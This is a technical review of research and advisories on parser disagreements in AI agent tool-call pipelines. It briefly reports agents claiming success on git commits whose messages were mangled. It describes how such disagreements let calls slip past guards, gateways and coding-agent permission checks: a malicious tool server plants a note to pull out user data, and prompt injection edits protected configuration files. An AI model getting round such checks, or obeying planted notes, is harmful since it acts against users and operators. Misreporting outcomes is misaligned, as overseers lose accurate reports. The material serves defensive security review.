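Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested twelve parser configurations and five schema validators for disagreements over arguments. They generated arguments for a small tool with three fields (an action, a path and a count), altered them with a fixed set of changes, and kept ordinary documents as controls. Each parser's real code received the raw bytes and returned either a call or a rejection. They called a result a *disagreement* if both parsers accepted the input but returned different calls, and a *split* if only one accepted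 it, in which case the request usually fails. The controls produced no disagreements.

Eleven of the twelve parser configurations were deployed software, which gives 55 pairs. On 22 inputs with a repeated or disguised name, 43 of those pairs disagreed at least once about the value of the affected field. The 43 come from a few design choices:

| Pair | Why the readings differ | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
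| Go decoders and parsers that return a generic object | Only the Go decoders ignore letter case | 18 |
| Go decoders and the two MCP SDKs | Same | 6 |
| Generic-object parsers and the two MCP SDKs | The SDKs supply a default when the exact name is missing | 12 |
| Python set to keep the first copy and the other generic-object parsers | They keep different copies of a repeated name | 5 |
| An older release of one Go library and the other two Go decoders | The older release ignored a null character at the end of a name | 2 |

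Inputs with altered letter case account for 36 of the 43 pairs. In those inputs, the altered name replaced the correct one, so the 12 pairs in the third row differ over whether a missing field gets a default.

The total of 43 disagreeing pairs out of 55 depends on which parsers the researchers chose, so it isn't the probability that a given agent stack has the problem. Three of the eleven configurations are one Python library with different settings. Two more are consecutive releases of the Go library segmentio/encoding: 0.5.3, which has the null-character fault, and 0.5.4, which fixed it. Without 0.5.3 and the first-copy Python setting, which requires extra code, 24 of the remaining 36 pairs still disagree, so the finding doesn't rest on unusual configurations. A shared programming language doesn't guarantee agreement either, since two of the Go decoders differed. The two MCP SDKs, however,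 agreed on all 22 inputs.

Those SDKs did differ on types, splitting on 21 of the 22 type inputs that at least one of them accepted. In each split, one SDK rejected the call. Twenty of the splits involved integers too large for 64 bits, so the result mostly repeats one difference. The other split involved the quoted number. The researchers explain how a guard could misjudge a converted value, but they didn't build an attack from it.

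They also collected tool schemas from the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and from six official reference servers. All 5,778 tools accepted undeclared top-level fields, and 99.8% specified no schema version. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 produced different arguments or verdicts depending on the component that processed them. For 541 of these, the arguments differed because some components filled in defaults and others didn't. For the other 17, some validators accepted the schema as valid and others rejected it. Defaults are therefore a common source of differences in deployed tools, but the survey didn't test how many of those defaults affect a permission decision.

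### From a disagreement to an unapproved action

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz turned three of these ambiguities into complete attacks. For each attack, they also tested a harmless call and an openly forbidden one as controls. As expected, the harmless call ran and the guard denied the forbidden one.

In the first, they ran the airline cancellation on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The guard used Go's old decoder with its default settings, and the executor used one of the MCP SDKs. The executor canceled another customer's booking and refunded $1,203. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks only that a reservation exists, so nothing after the guard could catch the mistake.

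The second attack put a harmless test command in a field that the schema didn't declare. The target was a code-interpreter tool that built a shell command from its arguments, and the guard checked one declared field for characters with a special meaning to the shell. The validator accepted the undeclared field, the guard didn't check it, and a forwarding layer passed it to the tool, which put it in the shell command. The shell then ran the test command.

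In the third attack, a data-loss filter blocked calls whose raw text contained a certain word. The researchers wrote one letter of a file name as an escape sequence, so the filter let the call through and the executor created a file with the blocked name. The same rule stopped the call when they applied it to the parsed name.

The audit log contained only the approved version each time. In the file attack, it stored the escaped name, so a search for the blocked word would also find nothing.

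### A tool server that adds a field

In a fourth experiment, the guard and the executor parsed the call identically but used different schemas, so the attack needed no unusual bytes. The attacker's tool server copied a file-reading tool from the official MCP filesystem server, including its name and schema, and added one required field called `encoding`. The agent read a shared note stating that this field should contain the name of the user's workstation, a name that appeared only in the user's request.

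The guard looked up its approved schema by the tool's name and found the official version, which allowed undeclared fields. It checked and logged the file path, then let the call through. The attacker's server received the workstation's name in 29 of 30 trials across three models.

The user's request in those trials told the model to follow the note exactly, which made the attack easier. With more neutral requests, the name still reached the attacker in 23 of 30 trials. Without the note, the name did not reach the attacker in any of 25 trials, though the models filled in the field 24 times with `utf-8`, an ordinary text encoding.

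The researchers repeated the experiment with ten τ-bench tools, giving each an extra field with a plausible name. The user's email address reached the attacker in 133 of 150 attempts. Anthropic's safety classifier stopped the other 17 before its model answered. In another variation, the attacker set the field's default value in the schema and gave no instruction anywhere. The models copied that value into their calls in 29 of 30 trials, so a model can fill in a default even when no validator does.

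This attack worked only because the guard's approved schema accepted undeclared fields and the guard identified the tool by name alone. If the guard had also checked which server offered the tool, it would have found no approved schema for the attacker's version.

### What each result required

The experiments combine real software with parts that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz wrote themselves:

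| Result | Attacker's position | Existing software | Researchers' own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's reservation canceled | On the call's path | Go decoder, MCP SDK, benchmark tool | Ownership rule |
| Unchecked field reached a shell | On the call's path | Schema validator | Character rule, and a forwarding layer modeled on gateways' source code |
| Blocked file name created | On the call's path | MCP SDK | Raw-text filter |
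| Denied deletion ran | On the call's path | MCP SDK | Guard, ID lookup rules and result matching |
| User data collected | Runs a tool server and writes content | MCP SDK, three models | Guard's lookup by tool name |

The first four results require an attacker who can rewrite a call in transit. The file attack can be carried out from fewer places than the reservation attack because escapes, unlike altered letter case, normally disappear when a later component parses the call and writes it out again. When a model had to write the call, the file attack failed in all 100 calls that contained the attacker's file name in some form. However, models do copy such features into JSON text inside a string argument.

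The reservation result is the easiest to apply to production systems because it depends only on Go's default behavior and an ordinary ownership rule. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also told the maintainers of three deployed products that the check and the action treated letter case differently. The call-ID result is the least certain. Its lookup rules are plausible, but the researchers didn't show that any deployed guard and executor use that combination.

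### Disagreements without an attacker

Some differences appear in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz asked six commercial models to call a tool with an optional field that had a default. Five left the field out in all 40 of their calls.

Omitting a field is usually harmless, as with the weather tool's `unit` field. But suppose a file-sharing tool has an optional `visibility` field that defaults to `public`, and the guard blocks any call where that field is set to `public`. If the model omits the field, the guard allows the call and the executor publishes the file. The guard's author can prevent this by treating a missing field as if it had its default value or by requiring the field. OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains the model's output to the schema, produced complete calls every time in the same test.

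Providers also differ in which schemas they accept. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's strict mode rejected every request whose schema used `oneOf`, a keyword for choosing between alternative forms, while OpenAI's default mode accepted it. A developer offering such a tool through several providers may have to maintain a simplified copy of the schema for some of them. The guard then needs to check each call against the schema the executor applies, whichever copy the model was given.

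## Checking protocol messages and gateways

In MCP, a tool call's arguments travel inside a JSON-RPC message. The message's outer fields are also JSON, so they have the same ambiguities, and the consequences can be worse. When two components disagree about an argument, the right tool acts on the wrong booking, but a disagreement about the tool's name means that the guard checks the arguments against the wrong schema and approves one tool while another runs.

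### Two faults in the MCP Go SDK

Before version 1.3.1, MCP's official Go library parsed protocol messages with Go's standard decoder, which ignores letter case in field names. The library therefore accepted a JSON-RPC message that wrote `Method` for `method`, which the official Python and TypeScript libraries would reject. OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) warns that a malicious client or server might have used this difference to get a message past a proxy that looked for the exact names. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported the fault (CVE-2026-27896), and the maintainers switched to the segmentio/encoding decoder in version 1.3.1.

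A second advisory (GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj) followed three weeks after the first. The new decoder treated a name ending in a null character as the same name without it, and if a message contained both, the decoder kept the later value. An attacker could therefore use the name with the null character to override the value that a filter had read. According to OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), Lacerenza reported this fault too. The SDK adopted the corrected release of the decoder in version 1.4.1.

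The first fix introduced a new fault because the maintainers replaced a whole parser to change one behavior. A new parser can differ from the old one on any input, so a test for letter case would have missed the null-character fault. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz observe that each fix removed the difference between one pair of readings and left the others as they were. An operator who had compared the old SDK's parsing with a filter's would have needed to repeat the whole comparison after upgrading.

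Importing the same decoder doesn't reproduce the SDK's fix, either. OSV lists segmentio/encoding as case-sensitive, but both releases that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ignored letter case. Most likely, the SDK turns on a stricter option that the researchers left off in their test harness. A team that copies the fix should test letter case in its own configuration.

### A gateway that rewrote the call

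Envoy AI Gateway is an open-source gateway that routes traffic to model providers and MCP servers. Before version 0.6.0, it had the same letter-case fault and also wrote the call, as it had parsed it, into a new message.

GCVE's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a proxy enforced a policy on tools, a gateway routed the calls that the proxy allowed, and an MCP server offered a harmless greeting tool and a restricted tool (GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg). When the client asked for the restricted tool openly, the proxy refused. The client then sent a message with the greeting tool in the correct name field and the restricted tool in a second field whose name differed only in letter case.

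| Component | Tool it read | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proxy | The greeting tool, because it used the exact field name | Logged the call as allowed and forwarded it with both fields |
| Envoy AI Gateway | The restricted tool, because it treated the two fields as one and kept the last value | Wrote a new message with only that tool, in the correct field |
| MCP server | The restricted tool, the only one in the message | Ran it |

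The altered call reached the server as a valid message, so even the strictest parser there would have accepted it. In the airline attack, the executor received both reservation numbers and could have refused the call. Here the gateway had removed the evidence the server would have needed to do the same. The proxy and the server both followed JSON-RPC's rule on letter case, but the altered call still got through.

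Rewriting a message helps a guard only if it happens before the guard's check. Here the gateway came after the policy proxy, so the proxy had already allowed the call based on one reading of the message when the gateway rewrote it using the other. If the gateway had come first, the proxy would have received the rewritten message, detected the restricted tool's name and blocked the call.

The proxy's log did record the full parameters, including the misspelled field, next to the verdict on the greeting tool. An investigator who knew what to look for could have found the attack there, but not in a log that kept only the tool's name and the verdict.

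The gateway had two case-insensitive parsers. It used the MCP Go SDK to decode the message and Sonic, a JSON library from ByteDance, in its own code. Upgrading the SDK would not have changed Sonic's behavior. GCVE also lists requests for prompts and resources as affected, so a rule that covered only tool calls would have missed them.

Version 0.6.0, released on May 5, changed both parsers. Envoy AI Gateway (2026) listed case-sensitive JSON among the ordinary bug fixes, as a fix for occasional errors with some providers' data, and listed the SDK upgrade under dependencies. Operators who upgrade quickly only for security notices had no reason to do so until the advisory appeared on May 19.

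GCVE's advisory recommends requiring exact letter case, rejecting unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and rewriting messages only when the gateway needs to. This gateway does seem to need some rewriting, because in the demonstration the client called each tool by a name with a prefix for its backend, and the server received the name without it.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz advise gateway authors to forward the object they validated instead of the bytes they received. This suits a gateway that makes the policy decision, which should send on exactly what it checked. The earlier recommendation to forward the message unchanged suits a gateway that only routes messages after another guard has made the decision. If that gateway has to change a field, it should first reject any message that parsers could read in more than one way.

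### What conformance tests miss

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a protocol's official test suite would catch such faults. In *MCPGuard*, they compared the official Python and TypeScript SDKs with the MCP specification and confirmed 13 requirements that the Python SDK didn't enforce and 19 that the TypeScript SDK didn't. For example, a server that asks the client for a model's output can specify how much weight it gives to cost. The value must be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001.

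The same SDK versions passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite and scored 96 and 94 on an independent one, but neither suite exposed any of the gaps. Such suites send messages to a running program and observe its replies, so they reveal little about the rules inside an SDK. A suite can also miss a gap because its own client library prevents it from building the invalid message that would expose the gap.

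Generated tests reproduced 27 of the findings. The other five concern behavior across several messages and rest on code review. Sun and colleagues also found two of the gaps in production. They tested public servers with malformed web addresses in two metadata fields, and all 32 servers that completed the opening handshake accepted them.

A missing check in an SDK is most dangerous when the guard's author also omitted it, believing that the SDK performs it.

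### Headers that repeat the body

Until July 2026, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of a request to learn which tool the client was calling. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database calls a minute and keep its test machines out of one region. In most cases Körbächer had seen, nobody wrote such rules, because parsing bodies at the edge of the network took a lot of computation and broke easily.

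The headers that the current MCP revision requires make such rules practical. A gateway still has to decrypt the connection, since encryption covers the headers too, but it can then apply the header rules it already uses for other web traffic. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* defines these headers:

| Header | What it copies from the body | Where clients must send it |
|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The protocol version in the request's metadata | Every request |
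| `Mcp-Method` | The method | Every request |
| `Mcp-Name` | The tool's or prompt's name, or the resource's address | Tool calls, prompt requests and resource reads |
| `Mcp-Param-` followed by a name | An argument that the tool's schema marks for copying | Tool calls that contain the argument |

Each of these values now appears in both the header and the body, and a component could rely on either copy. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers describes a malicious client that puts different values in the two places. The client could route a request to a less secure region, avoid a rate limit by naming another customer, or hide the real operation from a security policy.

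The protocol requires any server that processes the body to check that the headers match it, and to reject the request with HTTP status 400 if they don't. The proposal extends this requirement to gateways that process the body. A gateway that reads only the headers is exempt and can't make the comparison, so its policy relies on the tool server to make it. A server that skips the check works normally with clients whose headers match the body, so a reviewer has to send a deliberate mismatch to detect the problem.

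A match shows only that the two copies agree. The value may still come from a manipulated model or a hostile client. The proposal forbids gateways and servers from treating these headers as trusted input for security decisions. If a header names a customer, a separate check has to confirm that the authenticated user may act for that customer.

#### Comparing the two copies

Headers are text, but an argument in the body may be a number. The specification recommends comparing integers by value, so that `42` and `42.0` count as equal. A gateway rule that compares text would treat them as different, so it should convert the header to a number first. These headers can carry only integers, strings and booleans, and integers must be within the range that JavaScript represents exactly, which avoids the rounding problem.

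HTTP header names are case-insensitive, but header values and JSON-RPC field names are case-sensitive. A developer who uses one comparison function for all of them will get some of them wrong.

Headers also can't safely carry every character. If a value contains an accented letter, a control character or a space at either end, the client encodes it in Base64, which represents any data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols, and puts fixed markers around the result. Servers must decode the value before comparing it with the body. Körbächer warns that a gateway must do the same, or a rule about a region called São Paulo will silently fail to match. The data-loss filter that searched raw text had the same problem with the body.

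When a header is missing, a gateway that can't read the body can't distinguish a valid request from an invalid one. The client must omit the header if the argument is absent or null, but it may have broken the rules by sending the argument only in the body. The server must reject the invalid request, but a gateway rule that blocks certain header values won't match either one. If the policy depends on an argument, the gateway should require its header.

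The tool server's schema marks which arguments the client copies into headers, so a schema update can stop the gateway from receiving a header. Körbächer advises platform teams to review every such marking as part of their security policy.

#### The current error code

The error code for a mismatch is now `-32020`. The proposal originally assigned `-32001`, but Model Context Protocol (2026) then reserved `-32020` to `-32099` for the specification and left `-32000` to `-32019` to individual implementations, which could keep their existing codes. In late August, Körbächer still found the old number in the C# SDK's documentation and in parts of the proposal, which remains online as a historical record. The proposal is out of date in other ways too, such as allowing markings on arguments at any depth in a schema, while the current rules exclude arguments inside arrays or alternative forms.

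A client that relies on an outdated error code can end up using a less secure version of the protocol. If a client supports both old and new servers and doesn't recognize a modern error in the body of a 400 response, it assumes the server is old and tries the earlier handshake. A client that knows only `-32001` could therefore respond to a rejected mismatch by switching to a protocol version that has no rule against mismatches. A gateway could cause the same fallback by returning a 400 response with an empty body, which the specification permits. This risk is inferred from the specification rather than from a reported incident, but it is easy to test.

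#### Requests in older versions

Earlier protocol versions don't require servers to match headers against the body. A client using one can therefore send headers that don't match the body and bypass the policies of a gateway that trusts them. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that gateways with header-based policies check `MCP-Protocol-Version` and reject requests with an older version or none. Körbächer tells operators to add this check immediately and suggests that those who can't refuse older traffic send it through a path that inspects bodies.

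A tool server that supports very old clients may accept a request without a version header and assume the March 2025 version. The official TypeScript SDK's function for telling old requests from new ones looks for version metadata in the body, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A gateway in front of that server reads only the header. When a server supports both old and new requests, the reviewer should confirm that it and the gateway classify every request the same way.

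### Conflicting protocol versions

Under the older handshake, the client proposed a version in the body of its first message, and an HTTP header could already contain a different one. The Go SDK accepted requests in which the two differed. In *fix: reject initialize protocol version mismatch*, he-yufeng proposed that the SDK refuse them, and the change was still unmerged in June 2026. It initially broke some of the project's own tests, which had passed with mismatched versions while nothing compared them. Their helper code always put an older version in the header than the tests put in the body.

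The proposal that dropped the handshake from Model Context Protocol requires the header and the request's metadata to match in new traffic, but clients and servers still have to agree on the format of the version header. *Discussion: Where should MCP protocol version negotiation happen?* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini all sent two versions in one header, separated by a comma. The Python SDK read the list as a single unknown version and returned an error, even though it supported versions on the list.

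The error is inconvenient but safe. If developers make their software accept such lists, the gateway and the server need the same rule for choosing from them. Otherwise the gateway could apply the new revision's rules to a request that the server handles under the old ones.

### Batches

JSON-RPC lets a client send several requests as one array, called a batch. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added batches (*Key Changes*, 2025), and the June revision removed them (*Key Changes*, 2025). Speakeasy's *MCP release notes* quote the maintainers as seeing "no compelling use case for batching", and add that some users disagreed.

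Removing batching made a guard's job simpler. A guard for batches has to find every call in the array, decide whether one forbidden call should stop the rest, and match each result to its request. The call-ID experiments showed how easily this matching goes wrong. Under the current rules, an HTTP body must contain a single request or notification. The copied headers also depend on this rule, because one `Mcp-Name` can't describe several calls.

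Only the March 2025 revision included batches, so some components may still support them while others do not. A gateway should reject batch arrays unless its operator has a client that still needs them, in which case the gateway has to check every member. A guard that expects a single object should also reject an array instead of letting it through unchecked.

### Event streams

An MCP server can answer a request with one JSON object or with a stream of server-sent events, a text format for sending updates over an open HTTP connection. Each event consists of lines such as `id: 7`, and a blank line ends it. The boundaries between events therefore depend on line breaks, which can also appear in the data.

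Two software packages that write server-sent event (SSE) streams failed to remove line breaks. OSV's *eventsource-encoder vulnerable to SSE event injection* (2026) explains that anyone who controlled an event's name or ID could insert a line break and forge further fields or whole events (CVE-2026-44214), so the receiving program could read several events where the sending program meant to write one. GitLab Advisory Database's *sse-channel* (2026) describes a similar fault in another package (CVE-2026-44217) and notes that the receiver can't distinguish forged events from real ones.

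In an agent, this would affect the results of calls more than the calls themselves. If an MCP server used such a package and put an attacker's text in one of those fields, the attacker could forge an event that looks like a tool's result and enters the model's context. Until the July 2026 revision, servers could also send requests to the client over these streams. That revision forbids this, so a client that enforces it can refuse forged requests but not forged results.

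Missing boundaries can cause a different problem, denial of service. GitLab Advisory Database's *Advisories for Composer/Mcp/Sdk package* (2026) records that the client in MCP's PHP SDK stored incoming data without a size limit until it saw the blank line. A server that never sent the blank line could fill the client's memory. Packagist's *PKSA-p9gd-j6gr-6f9t Security Advisory* lists versions from 0.5.0 up to, but not including, 0.7.1 as affected (CVE-2026-53965).

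Model providers also stream tool calls, and a harness may have to handle one that stops halfway. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off argument documents at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, a parser in the agent framework LangChain closed the object and returned 1, a value the model never sent. Strict parsers rejected the fragment. In a separate test, a vLLM parser read a call with a repeated argument as a stream and produced a file path that wasn't in the original. The researchers didn't build attacks from either result. A guard can avoid both problems by waiting for the complete call and checking the same text the executor will use.

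### Agent2Agent and other translations

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to give each other tasks, can carry the same operations in several encodings, including JSON-RPC, the gRPC framework's binary format, and ordinary HTTP requests with JSON bodies. Each encoding has its own rules for repeated, missing and unknown fields. A gateway that accepts one encoding and sends another has to decode and rewrite every message, as Envoy AI Gateway did.

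The documented failures in this area come from MCP, so caution about A2A is based on its design. A guard in front of a translating gateway approves a message in one encoding, but the receiving agent acts on a message in another. Placing the guard after the gateway lets it check what the agent will receive. If that isn't possible, tests should compare each message's meaning before and after translation, since the bytes will differ even when the meaning is the same.

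### When the gateway's own state decides

Even if every component parses a message identically, a gateway can take its policy from one input and its destination from another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this fault in agentgateway, another open-source gateway. A client could take the session ID from a connection to a sensitive server and reuse it on a second route that had a permissive policy. The gateway then applied the permissive policy but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. Version 1.4.0 records which group of servers each session belongs to and compares that group with the route before resuming the session.

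The July revision removes protocol-level sessions, so new traffic no longer has this mechanism. Gateways that serve older clients still need it. Tracing each message only through the JSON parsers would not have revealed the fault.

Kuadrant's MCP Gateway had a related problem with a header meant for internal use. GitLab Advisory Database's *MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that a first request carrying this header skipped the check on the client's session token and let the caller choose the destination server. The only protection was a shared value in another header, and the source code contained a fixed default for that value. A gateway should remove such internal headers from any outside request before processing it.

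### Questions for a gateway review

1. **Which parsers does the gateway contain?** The answer includes the parsers inside SDKs and other dependencies, with their versions and options. For the MCP Go SDK, 1.4.1 is the lowest version without either of the faults described here.
2. **Does it forward the message it received or write a new one?** If it writes a new one, the reviewer should capture the traffic on both sides and compare the method, tool name, arguments and ID.
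3. **Where is the policy decision made?** Any component that rewrites calls after that point can change what the decision applies to.
4. **How does it treat fields that the protocol doesn't define?** Rejecting them stops disguised names, but it can also block legitimate fields from a newer revision, so the gateway needs an update plan.
5. **If it relies on headers, which component compares them with the body?** The reviewer should send mismatched, missing and encoded values through the whole stack, and repeat the test with an older protocol version.
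6. **What else can change the policy or the destination?** Candidates include the URL path, the session, internal headers and cached tool schemas.
7. **What does it log?** A record of the outgoing call beside the approved one makes an alteration visible, and the request's ID allows an investigator to match them.

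## Checking commands, file paths and configuration

Even if the guard and the executor decode a call into the same arguments, a shell, a file system or a configuration loader may parse one of those arguments again after the guard has approved it. The result can depend on the operating system, the current directory and the files that exist at that moment.

### How coding agents match commands against rules

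Coding agents run so many commands that users want to approve the routine ones in advance. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a command, deny it or require the user's confirmation ("ask" rules), with `*` standing for any text. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

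These rules match text, but a shell command has structure, so Claude Code partially parses the command before matching. It splits a line at separators such as semicolons, pipes and newlines, and skips the prompt only if every part qualifies. A deny rule applies if it matches any part, including a command nested inside another. Claude Code also strips prefixes such as `timeout` that only run another command. It doesn't strip environment runners such as `npx` or `docker exec`, so a rule that allows any text after one of these lets it run any program.

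The shell then replaces an unquoted wildcard with the names of matching files, and if a file's name looks like an option, the program treats it as one. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it runs without asking because they normally only read data, but some of them have options that write files or start programs. It therefore asks the user before running one of those with an unquoted wildcard. It also asks when it can't fully parse a command.

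Anthropic still warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule covers the way the model usually writes the command. It doesn't match the same program called by its full path or from inside a second shell. Similarly, a deny rule on other tools can match a single argument's value, but it never matches an argument the model left out, which is why the file-sharing guard described earlier missed a public default.

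Limits set by the operating system don't depend on how the model writes a command. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on a Bash command and any process it starts. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, so protecting a file takes both a permission rule and a sandbox setting.

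### How command checks have failed

Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code ran too many commands without asking the user to confirm them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an attacker who could get text into the model's context could use these commands to read a file and send its contents over the network.

A later set of faults involved the patterns that were supposed to keep trusted commands harmless. Claude Code ran several read-only programs without asking and used regular expressions to block their dangerous options. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, described eight ways around those patterns:

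| Faults | What the check missed |
|---|---|
| 3 | A trusted command had another option that could run a program or write a file |
| 1 | Git accepts shortened option names, and the pattern blocked only the full name |
| 1 | A text-editing program has its own small language, which includes an instruction to run commands |
| 2 | The pattern and the program divided the line into arguments differently |
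| 1 | Bash assembled a new command from variables after the check |

The two faults in the fourth row are parser differentials in the strict sense. In one, the pattern skipped the word after every option, as if every option took a value. When an option took none, the program treated the skipped word as the command to run. In the other, the pattern accepted a single word containing a variable, and the shell then expanded the variable into spaces, splitting the word into several arguments.

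MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists version 1.0.93 as the fix. RyotaK reports that Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist. An option that nobody thought of runs without approval under a blocklist but causes an unnecessary prompt under an allowlist.

Other agents had similar gaps. *Takedown* (2025) tested how several unnamed coding agents detect characters that have a special meaning to the shell. One agent missed a command placed after a line break, and another allowed command substitution, in which the shell runs a nested command and inserts its output. Two asked the user whenever special characters appeared, which is cruder but requires less parsing.

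Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories about shell-approval bypasses between July 2025 and October 2026. Ten mainstream coding agents and similar tools account for 58, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for the other 113.

Li also tested eight agents as they stood in November 2026. Li ran each command through the vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, in Bash in an isolated container, where monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a case as a violation only if the checker allowed the command and the command did something the policy prohibited. Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, seven of them parser differentials, and is withholding the details of those that vendors haven't yet patched. Each checker also allowed between 2 and 21 of 33 working examples from already public advisories.

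The most widespread problem was that checkers approved programs that normally read files without considering that the programs' arguments could make them write a file or start another program. Every checker allowed some of these commands even though it had split them up exactly as Bash did, so a perfect shell parser would leave much of the problem in place. The checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of 55 such cases. One agent had separate hand-written checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20. Li's early prototype, which lacked rules for individual programs, allowed 32.

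In one agent, a matching allow rule also switched off the operating system's sandbox. None of the 55 cases made a lasting change to a file with the sandbox on, but 39 of them ran without it when allow rules for read-only programs were in place. A reviewer should check that approving a command never loosens the sandbox.

Two models then operated the complete products under configured restrictions, and the prohibited effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. The prompts asked for the test commands directly, so the trials show that the gaps can be reached in the complete products but don't estimate how often a real attack would work.

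Li's proposed replacement, ShellPlan, accepts a limited part of Bash's syntax, compiles the command into a plan of programs and arguments, checks the arguments against a list of permitted forms, and starts the programs itself instead of passing the command to a shell. It admitted none of 4,174 harmful test commands. It also referred some harmless commands to the user, 12 of 161 in one test set and all 108 read-only steps in recorded sessions of the OpenHands agent. The agent began every command in those sessions by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Six frontier models still completed all their standard development tasks under ShellPlan. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 without a gate, partly because some of the tasks called for syntax that ShellPlan refuses.

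### Commands that change on the way to the shell

A command can also change between the model and the program with no attacker involved. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It divides a command's path into five steps: the harness serializes the call, a wrapper passes it to a shell, the shell parses it, the operating system hands the arguments to a program, and the program parses them.

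Rerunning the recorded commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers kept each harness's way of launching commands but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received. They then used the receiver's parser to compare that text with what the model had written, since two different strings can have the same meaning in a shell. They attributed each mismatch to the first step at which the meaning differed.

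The main data came from Claude Code and Codex on Windows: 47,828 shell calls that six developers at one company made over 11 weeks. Of these, 11,982 contained something that a step might alter, such as a pair of backslashes, a quoted argument or very long text. The meaning changed in 1,199 calls (10.0% of those 11,982 and about 2.5% of the total). For Claude Code's Bash tool alone, the rate was 12.0% (902 of 7,491).

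The wrapper for that tool merged pairs of backslashes into single ones and cut off long commands. The cut-off commands failed with an error, which made the problem visible. Of the 663 commands with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed a fix, 535 did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

These rates apply only to Windows. On Linux, Bash received the command unchanged whenever the harness passed it as an argument, including in 4,012 calls by nine developers. The command changed only when the harness typed it into an interactive terminal, escaped or split it first, or used a different shell.

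Most of the errors that did appear were misleading. Of 426 Bash and Python parse errors in the Windows sessions, 306 came from valid text that had changed before it reached the parser, but each was reported to the agent as a mistake in its own command. In a separate test, 13 models wrote correct Git commit commands with quotation marks in the message. Git recorded the intended message in 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent reported success anyway.

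The repair, called INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty step doesn't parse, such as a file that the shell loads. If no route can carry the command unchanged, INTACT refuses it. Yang and colleagues took 173 failed benchmark tasks in which a call had changed and replayed the agent's recorded actions with the faulty steps repaired. Of these, 137 (79.2%) passed. None of the 187 failures without a changed call passed, which supports the diagnosis that the changed calls caused the other failures.

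One way of launching PowerShell, a Windows shell, had two faulty steps. Fixing both recovered 69 tasks, fixing only the earlier one recovered 31, and fixing only the later one recovered none. A team that sees some improvement after fixing one step may therefore still have a fault in a later step.

The study measured reliability and doesn't report whether any changed command would have matched a different permission rule. But a rule matches the command the model wrote, so any later change takes effect unchecked. A repair can create the same problem, because a rule applied to the repaired command might match only an instruction to load a file. Yang and colleagues advise harness authors to keep applying permission rules to the original command.

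Tool servers alter values too. Ten of the 22 MCP servers in the study changed at least one test value. One server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success. A guard in front of it would have approved a different address from the one the server fetched.

### File paths

Cursor, an AI code editor, protects certain files from its own agent, including one that lists the MCP servers to start. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) explains that versions up to 1.6.23 compared the names of these files case-sensitively. Windows and macOS normally ignore case in file names, so a path with different capitals passed the check and still reached the protected file. An attacker could use prompt injection to change that file and run code. According to Lakera's account of the flaw, Cursor 1.7 normalizes paths and ignores case when comparing them.

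The guard should compare names by the rules of the file system that holds the file. A deny rule fails if the guard treats two spellings as different files and the file system treats them as the same one, as happened in Cursor. Ignoring case everywhere isn't safe either, because it can make an allow rule too broad. On a typical Linux system, `Docs` and `docs` are separate directories, so a case-insensitive rule that allows one also allows the other.

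The spelling of a path can vary in more than letter case. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025), published a month after the first Cursor advisory, covers path quirks in NTFS, the main Windows file system. Yang and colleagues came across one such quirk by accident. On Windows, a colon in a file name can refer to a hidden stream of data attached to another file. When an MCP file server received a name with a colon, it wrote the data to a hidden stream and reported success.

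A path inside the project can also lead outside it through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools apply an allow rule only if both the requested path and its final target match, and a deny rule if either one does. If the tools can't work out where a path leads, for example because links form a loop, they refuse the request.

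The target can also change between the check and the use. When Claude Code's tools open a file, they confirm that the path still leads to the approved location. In an audit of earlier ShellPlan versions, Li found writes that escaped the workspace when someone replaced a parent directory with a link after approval. The later version opens a path one directory at a time and refuses links along the way. It also refuses to write to a file that has a second name elsewhere (a hard link), because comparing paths can't reveal that both names refer to the same file. In 1,000 rounds with another program constantly swapping a directory for a link, ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the workspace, but 741 rounds ended in errors it didn't handle.

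Checking a network path can itself do harm. Anthropic notes that looking up such a path can contact the computer it names, and on Windows this can send that computer the user's credentials. A guard should therefore recognize a network path from its text before resolving it.

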